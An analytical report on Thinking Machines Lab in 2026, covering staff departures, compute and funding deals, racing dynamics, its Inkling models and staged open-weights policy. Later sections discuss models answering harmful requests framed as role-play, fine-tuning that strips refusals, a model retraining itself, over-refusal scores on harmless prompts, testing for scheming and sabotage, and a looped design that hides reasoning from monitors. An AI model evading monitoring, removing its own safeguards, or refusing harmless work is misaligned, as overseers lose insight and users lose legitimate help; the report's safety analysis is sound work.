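Disagreement over leadership is one possible explanation for the departures. In the week they left, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz reportedly met Murati, told her they were unhappy with the company's direction, and proposed that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with his productivity in recent months. Veeravalli also mentions failed talks in 2025 about selling the company as a source of disagreement. Under the reported voting terms, the board could not have outvoted Murati, so colleagues who could not persuade her could do little but accept her decision or leave. But the three were already talking to OpenAI and Meta when they made their proposal, so it may have been a last condition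 for staying more than the cause of the break.

There were also reasons to doubt the company's prospects. In January 2026 it had one product, Tinker, and had not said when it would release its own model. The former OpenAI researcher said people inside the company had been frustrated by the lack of a clear product direction, but that their frustration had eased by then. Kahn and Goldman noted that Zoph would report to Simo, the head of products, rather than to OpenAI's head of research, which may mean that he and his colleagues wanted to build products. They also suggested that younger laboratories might struggle to get enough chips for their research. The Nvidia agreement came two months later, too late to influence anyone who left in January.

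These departures may not reveal much about the company in particular. In June and July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence, which had far less interest in selling products and had considered releasing nothing before a breakthrough in safety, lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* (2026) gives several reasons AI founders leave so readily: many are researchers more than entrepreneurs, the laboratories are building very similar things, and founders can sell some of their shares early, which weakens the usual financial reason to stay.

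None of the people who left publicly gave safety as a reason, though some may have kept such worries to themselves, especially if they owned shares in the company. Still, those whose destinations are known went to OpenAI and Meta, which were spending far more on the race than Thinking Machines Lab was, an odd choice for anyone who thought Murati was moving too fast. Weng's departure still matters to safety because she had led safety research at OpenAI, was the co-founder most closely associated with the subject, and left to work on a technology that could speed up AI development considerably.

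### The agreement with Nvidia

On March 10, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a multiyear partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Starting in early 2027, Thinking Machines will deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia's next generation of AI computers, to train frontier models and run its products for customers. The two companies will also design training and serving systems for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia made what the companies called a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines, but they did not disclose its size.

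A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power that the industry also uses as a rough measure of computing capacity. An advanced AI chip, with its share of networking and cooling, needs roughly 2 to 3 kilowatts, so a gigawatt, or a million kilowatts, could run about 330,000 to 500,000 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a data center of this size costs around $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. Those are estimates for the industry, and the price in this agreement is not public.

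If such a data center costs $50 billion, the whole seed round would have paid for 4 percent of it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore almost certainly has to rent most of the capacity or find someone else to finance it. The announcement did not specify who would own the machines or give a date for reaching the full gigawatt.

Axios reported in *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* that only the largest laboratories had approached a gigawatt by March 2026. It took the Nvidia agreement as a sign that Murati meant to compete at the frontier and not only sell tools for other companies' models, which seems right. But the leaders were planning on a larger scale. OpenAI and Nvidia had signed a letter of intent in September 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts, and Anthropic expected to receive more than one gigawatt from Google during 2026. If all these plans went ahead on time, Thinking Machines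 Lab would reach the 2026 scale of a leading laboratory in 2027 or later.

In April the company added a multibillion-dollar agreement with Google's cloud business for access to Nvidia's GB300 chips. Google is also one of the rivals the company is trying to catch up with.

### The search for money

The company has spent much of the time since its seed round in talks with investors. In November 2025 it was discussing a valuation of $50 billion, $55 billion or $60 billion, compared with $12 billion four months earlier. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Thinking Machines Aims to Quadruple Valuation to $60 Billion* cited Bloomberg for those figures and noted that the talks were at an early stage. No round had been announced when the January departures began. The former OpenAI researcher thought Simo might have timed the hires to disrupt the talks, since investors dislike founders leaving, but offered no direct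 evidence of her motive.

On September 3, 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* made new funding talks public. It first reported a round of at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, with Accel in talks to lead. The outlet soon revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion and added that Nvidia would supply about half. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) pointed out that many other publications had already repeated the lower figure. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had described the talks to its own investors, so they are better sourced than most rumors, though Andreessen Horowitz also gains if Thinking Machines Lab looks valuable.

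On these terms, the company would be worth $45 billion to $46 billion after the investment, and the new investors would own 11 to 13 percent of it. Nvidia's half of the investment would buy about 6 percent, on top of its existing stake. The $40 billion valuation before the investment is more than three times the July 2025 valuation, but well below the figures discussed in November 2025, before three of the four co-founders had left and before the company had released a model.

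The company was still preparing the funding round on November 6, according to Statsenko's Russian news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*. By early December, it had not announced that the round had closed.

### What this means for racing

By mid-2026 some of the expertise that the new laboratory was supposed to spread beyond a few companies had gone back to OpenAI, where many of the founders had started. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the effect on safety depends on whether OpenAI is ahead. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities, enmity is at its maximum of 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead, which gives it a safety level of 0.3. The leader's safety level rises to 0.4 if returning staff add 0.1 to its capability, but falls to 0.2 if they add 0.1 to the runner-up's. Strengthening an incumbent is therefore dangerous mainly when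 it is close behind another company, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close together.

Researchers who change employers also know how far along their old colleagues are, and in the model such knowledge can make disaster more likely. These moves may also reduce enmity between companies, because people who have worked together, and may do so again, have less reason to see a rival's success as a catastrophe. In the model, lower enmity makes everyone more careful. The model cannot show which effect is stronger, and Apple's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of extracting confidential information from job candidates suggests that frequent moves do not always make companies friendlier.

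Higher pay for staff is a more certain cost. Each competing offer raises what other laboratories must pay to keep their employees, and they have to recover the money from customers or investors. Universities and nonprofit safety groups recruit some of the same people and cannot come close to matching these pay packages. Another well-funded laboratory makes this worse, even if it hires people to do safety work.

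Unlike an ordinary investor, Nvidia earns money when Thinking Machines Lab buys its chips, whether or not the laboratory ever makes a profit. If Nvidia invested $3 billion and the gigawatt of computing power brought it $35 billion in sales, the investment would equal less than 9 percent of those sales. Nvidia also gains from having many customers, since a few very large ones could bargain harder or turn to chips of their own, as Google has. It has commercial reasons to keep additional laboratories in the race, and no comparable reason to want any of them to slow down. This does not mean that Nvidia created the competition, since Accel and Andreessen Horowitz were also willing to fund it.

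Murati argues that the agreement speeds up work on AI that people can shape for themselves. A broader reply to the worry about racing is that a company without such resources has little influence over frontier AI. Some safety problems may appear only in very capable models, and a laboratory that cannot train one has to study them in somebody else's. It will also lose customers if its models are much worse. The departures lend this argument some support, since Axios found that top researchers care a great deal about access to computing power, and a laboratory that cannot offer it will have trouble keeping them.

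The reply is convincing for a company that wants to build frontier models, but influence does not always require them. Thinking Machines Lab used existing open models for its work on reproducible outputs, which other developers quickly adopted. Redwood Research studies AI control without gigawatt-scale computing power. The larger sums give Thinking Machines Lab a chance to set an example at the frontier, but they also make that harder. A company that owes payments on hundreds of thousands of chips needs revenue from its models, and each month it holds one back for further testing costs it more than it would have in 2025.

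## The company's own models and the staged release of weights, May to November 2026

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model on July 15, 2026, five days after publishing an essay on its mission, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*. In it, the company argued that people should shape AI in many places because the knowledge AI needs is spread among them. For example, a chef working out a recipe or a shopkeeper rearranging a display knows things that nobody has written down and that keep changing. The argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planning fails because planners cannot collect such knowledge. The company makes an exception for chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed, the rules are public and AI can advance without people.

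The company argues similarly on values that if a handful of laboratories decide how models behave, anyone who takes control of one gains a great deal of power. Laboratories also use each flagship model to produce training data and rewards for the next, so traits carry over from one model to the next, and every user gets the same ones. Thinking Machines wants people to put their own values into a model's weights. It argues that a prompt changes only a model's surface behavior, and that a model would be easy to attack if a prompt could change its core behavior.

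This criticism still applies in part to the company's own models. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains that the company trained Inkling partly on the output of Kimi K2.5, then used Inkling to teach an early version of the smaller Inkling-Small through on-policy distillation. The main difference is that customers can retrain these models.

Interaction models, the subject of the company's May post, apply the same thinking to how people use AI. Most people type a message and wait, which leaves little room to correct a model while it works. An interaction model handles live exchanges in more than one medium, so a person can interrupt it or change their mind aloud. The company builds this ability into the model instead of adding software around it, and expects the ability to improve as the model becomes more capable.

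Anyone who can reshape a model's values can also reshape it to do harm. The company acknowledges this in the essay, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann on how close the useful and harmful sides of technology are. It responds that safety is a continuing process of human judgment, and that it will give people better tools and look for ways to make models safer without taking away ownership. This is more an aim than a safeguard. Hayek's argument is also weaker here. In a market, a shopkeeper with poor judgment loses customers to others, so variety helps even if many people choose badly. But if one person trains a model to help make a pathogen, everyone else's good judgment does not undo the harm.

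### Inkling

Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model that accepts text, images and audio as input and produces text. The company trained it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens and released the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model.

Inkling has 975 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion of them for each token, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the router sends each token to 6 of 256 experts, and two more experts process every token. The model can therefore store a lot of knowledge while doing about 4 percent of the arithmetic that using every parameter would require.

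The model must still keep all its experts in memory, because it may use any of them for the next token. Its 975 billion parameters take up 1.95 terabytes at two bytes each, and the company recommends eight or sixteen high-end Nvidia chips to run the full version. A compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes, so few individuals can run Inkling, though anyone may download it.

A standard rule puts training at about six operations per active parameter per token: two as the token passes forward through the model and four as the error signal passes back. For Inkling, that gives

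6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, even if the model's weights are open. Inkling is only about 11 percent over the threshold on this estimate, which is approximate and leaves out the later reinforcement learning. Unlike the company's 2025 safety pledges, these duties would be legally binding.

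### How far behind the frontier

The company stated at the launch that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed. Its model card includes these results:

| Test | Inkling | Best other open-weights model listed | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (expert-level questions) | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) | 53.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing real software) | 54.3% | 62.1% (GLM 5.2) | 80.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
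| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 63.8% | 82.7% (GLM 5.2) | 89.5% (GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 97.1% | 99.2% (GLM 5.2) | 99.9% (Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol) |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 79.8% | 81.4% (Nemotron 3 Ultra) | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Inkling fell well short of the frontier performance the founders had promised in science and programming. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could already download, beat it on four of these five tests. Inkling did better at following instructions, which matters for a model that customers are supposed to adapt.

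The second generation narrowed some of these gaps. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines several benchmarks into one index. Inkling 2 Small, launched on November 5, scored 31 on it, according to the firm's *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the leading model's score as 65. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second at 62, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.

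Inkling's July score of 41 is not directly comparable with its successor's score, because Artificial Analysis (2026) made the index much harder in October by adding two tests, revising three and removing three. Inkling-Small scored 40 on the July version (Artificial Analysis, *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling*, 2026) but 13 on the November version, where Inkling 2 Small scored 18 points higher.

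Inkling 2 Small is also cheap, costing $1.18 per task on the index compared with $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis expected it to become the highest-scoring open-weights model from outside China once Thinking Machines Lab released its weights. That gives the company a place in the market without a frontier model. Because the scores are so public, the race model implies that the company is too far behind to affect the leader's caution.

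### The policy on releasing weights

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which Thinking Machines published after releasing both first-generation models, explains how the company decides what to release. The company cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them. Defenders could use such a model to repair their systems, but attackers could use it against anyone who had not yet made those repairs. The company therefore rejects releasing weights indiscriminately.

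It proposes to widen access in stages:

- Selected defenders use the model on the company's computers, find weaknesses and repair their systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
- The public uses it while the company watches for misuse.
- Anyone can download the weights.

Hosted fine-tuning on Tinker falls between ordinary use and open weights. It carries more risk than only letting people ask a model questions, but the company can still monitor customers and cut them off. The company does not treat the stages as a fixed sequence, and a model may stop at any of them. It promises to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each point.

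Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company ran three sets of internal tests. The first measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio.

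Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's model spec, and Handshake AI examined conversations about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. According to the company, the testers found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow or, "where relevant", found no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The post gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how close any result was.

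The model card includes scores for FORTRESS, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that resemble them. Inkling scored 78 percent on the dangerous requests, slightly above the best of the other open models listed, and 96 percent on the harmless ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 96 percent on the dangerous requests but only 55 percent on the harmless ones. The company acknowledged that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or worded indirectly, and advised businesses to add their own filters.

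Because fine-tuning can remove refusals, the company also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the weapons and hacking tests. These versions offered no help beyond what existing open models provide. This test is the most informative one, since it resembles what an attacker would do first. But a determined attacker could then train the model on specialist material, and testing a version trained only to stop refusing may not reveal how dangerous the model could become.

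The company also hopes to keep some dangerous abilities out of its models. Much of biology depends on specific protocols and results that a model learns from particular documents, so a developer might remove those documents before training. Early studies found that such filtering lowers scores on harmful tasks while leaving unrelated abilities intact. Thinking Machines describes whether filtering works as an open question, because a capable model may infer the missing information. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill, one of the abilities the company is working hardest to improve.

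### The argument from marginal risk

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weights models posed. This argument about marginal risk is convincing for Inkling. GLM 5.2 and other stronger models were already available, so an attacker had little reason to choose Inkling, and withholding it would have denied researchers and businesses a useful model for little gain in safety.

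The reasoning is less reassuring if every open developer uses it. Suppose developers rate dangerous capability out of 100 and consider a model safe to release if it is no more than 3 points above the highest-rated model already available. Five releases, each 3 points above the last, would raise the level by 15 points, even though no developer had added a risk it considered material. A rule against any increase would stop a careful company from raising the level itself, but the company could still release a model as dangerous as a careless rival's, so the least cautious developer would set the standard for everyone.

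Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customization or its accessibility would make existing dangers easier to exploit. That is better than comparing test scores alone, but the company settled this question too by pointing out that comparable or stronger models could already be downloaded. A fixed limit would stop the upward creep, but the post does not set a level of danger at which the company would withhold a model whatever its rivals had done.

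The company acknowledges that its approach is incomplete and that it has not resolved what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt a release, or how to measure whether society is ready. It promised a more detailed framework with access criteria and stop conditions but gave no date, and when it launched Inkling 2 Small in November it still referred readers to the original post. These questions will matter more as its models improve. Axios reported in July that the company was training more powerful successors to Inkling. If one of them becomes the strongest open model, the company will not be able to rely on comparisons with stronger ones.

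### Staged release in practice

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Total and active parameters | Release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | July 15 | 975 billion, 41 billion | Same day |
| Inkling-Small | Preview on July 15 | 276 billion, 12 billion | July 30 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 594 billion, 17 billion | Planned for the following week |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November 20 | 26 billion, 3 billion | Same day |

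Only the two middle models launched before their weights were due to be released. The company was still training Inkling-Small to write software during the two weeks before it released the weights, so any test of the preview covered a version that was worse at programming than the one people could eventually download.

Inkling 2 Small is the clearest example of the policy in practice. Thinking Machines first offered the model on Tinker with closed weights. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company said it intended to release the weights the next week, after outside safety testing and red-teaming were complete. This plan left the weight release, which cannot be undone, until last, as the policy requires. But the company skipped the stages meant for selected defenders and vetted researchers. Because anyone can use Tinker, the public could use and fine-tune the model before outside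 testers had finished. Programmers had also tried early versions, under the name Fledge-Alpha, in the coding tool OpenCode, in a trial meant to assess performance.

A week is enough to run standard tests, and a skilled team can find many weaknesses in that time. The testers may also have started before the launch. But a week is much too short for the policy's other purposes, which are to learn how people misuse a model and to let defenders prepare. The company compares its early stages to the private warning that security researchers give a software maker before they publish a flaw, which commonly lasts about 90 days. Thinking Machines reasonably argues that the stages must move quickly or the lessons will be out of date, and stronger Chinese models were already available for download. Still, announcing a release for the next week pressures a company to treat the remaining tests as a formality.

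### Reasoning that nobody can read

Inkling 2 Mini raises a different safety problem. It is a looped transformer, so each token passes through some layers more than once. Twelve of its 24 layers run three times, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026). The extra passes improve the reasoning of a model small enough to run on a laptop. They also let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and reading a model's written reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it is planning something harmful.

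The company measured this effect with a research model whose number of loops can vary. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, the model could handle tasks that take a person 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. With more loops, its written reasoning became shorter but stayed readable, and it was no more likely to sabotage its tasks.

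Thirty-seven seconds is not alarming, but the figure more than doubled, and the same design in a much larger model could hide far more reasoning. Readable reasoning can also omit important information. The company released the research model so that others can investigate, and this is the best example so far of the open safety research it promised in 2025. The release also gave other developers a working example of a design that could make their models harder to monitor.

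### What stayed closed

The company has published the weights of its models and much of their architecture, but little about their training data. Inkling's model card describes the data as public material, third-party material and synthetic text, without naming a dataset. In *Inkling*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and that the separate training data document contained "almost nothing of interest". AIAL's *Inkling* (2026), an outside evaluation of the company's public summary of its training data, gave the summary's general information section 77 out of 100 for completeness but 46 for clarity.

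Thinking Machines argues that open weights let people inspect and revise the choices that went into a model. People can revise the model, but the weights don't record the choices that produced it. A researcher who finds that Inkling is biased on some subject can measure the bias and remove it with further training. Without the original training data, however, the researcher cannot trace the bias to its source or repeat the training. By the standard of open science, the company has been more open with its fine-tuning methods than with its own models.

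### Models for AI research

The mission essay criticizes the industry's push toward autonomy and its habit of rating models by how long they can work alone. Four months later, the company promoted Inkling 2 Small for its gains in "long-horizon autonomous work" and listed results under the heading "Coding and Autoresearch". On a test that involved rewriting chip programs to run faster, the model solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks within ten hours, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra. This put it much closer to the frontier than its overall score suggests, but it scored under 6 percent on a test of scientific research tasks.

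The company had already shown Inkling fine-tuning itself in July. Asked to become a model that never uses the letter "e", Inkling wrote a plan, produced training data, ran the job on Tinker and loaded its new weights. This was a toy task, but the same steps could remove a model's safeguards. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes tests for weapons, hacking, harmful content, vulnerable users and loss of control, but not for how much a model could speed up AI research.
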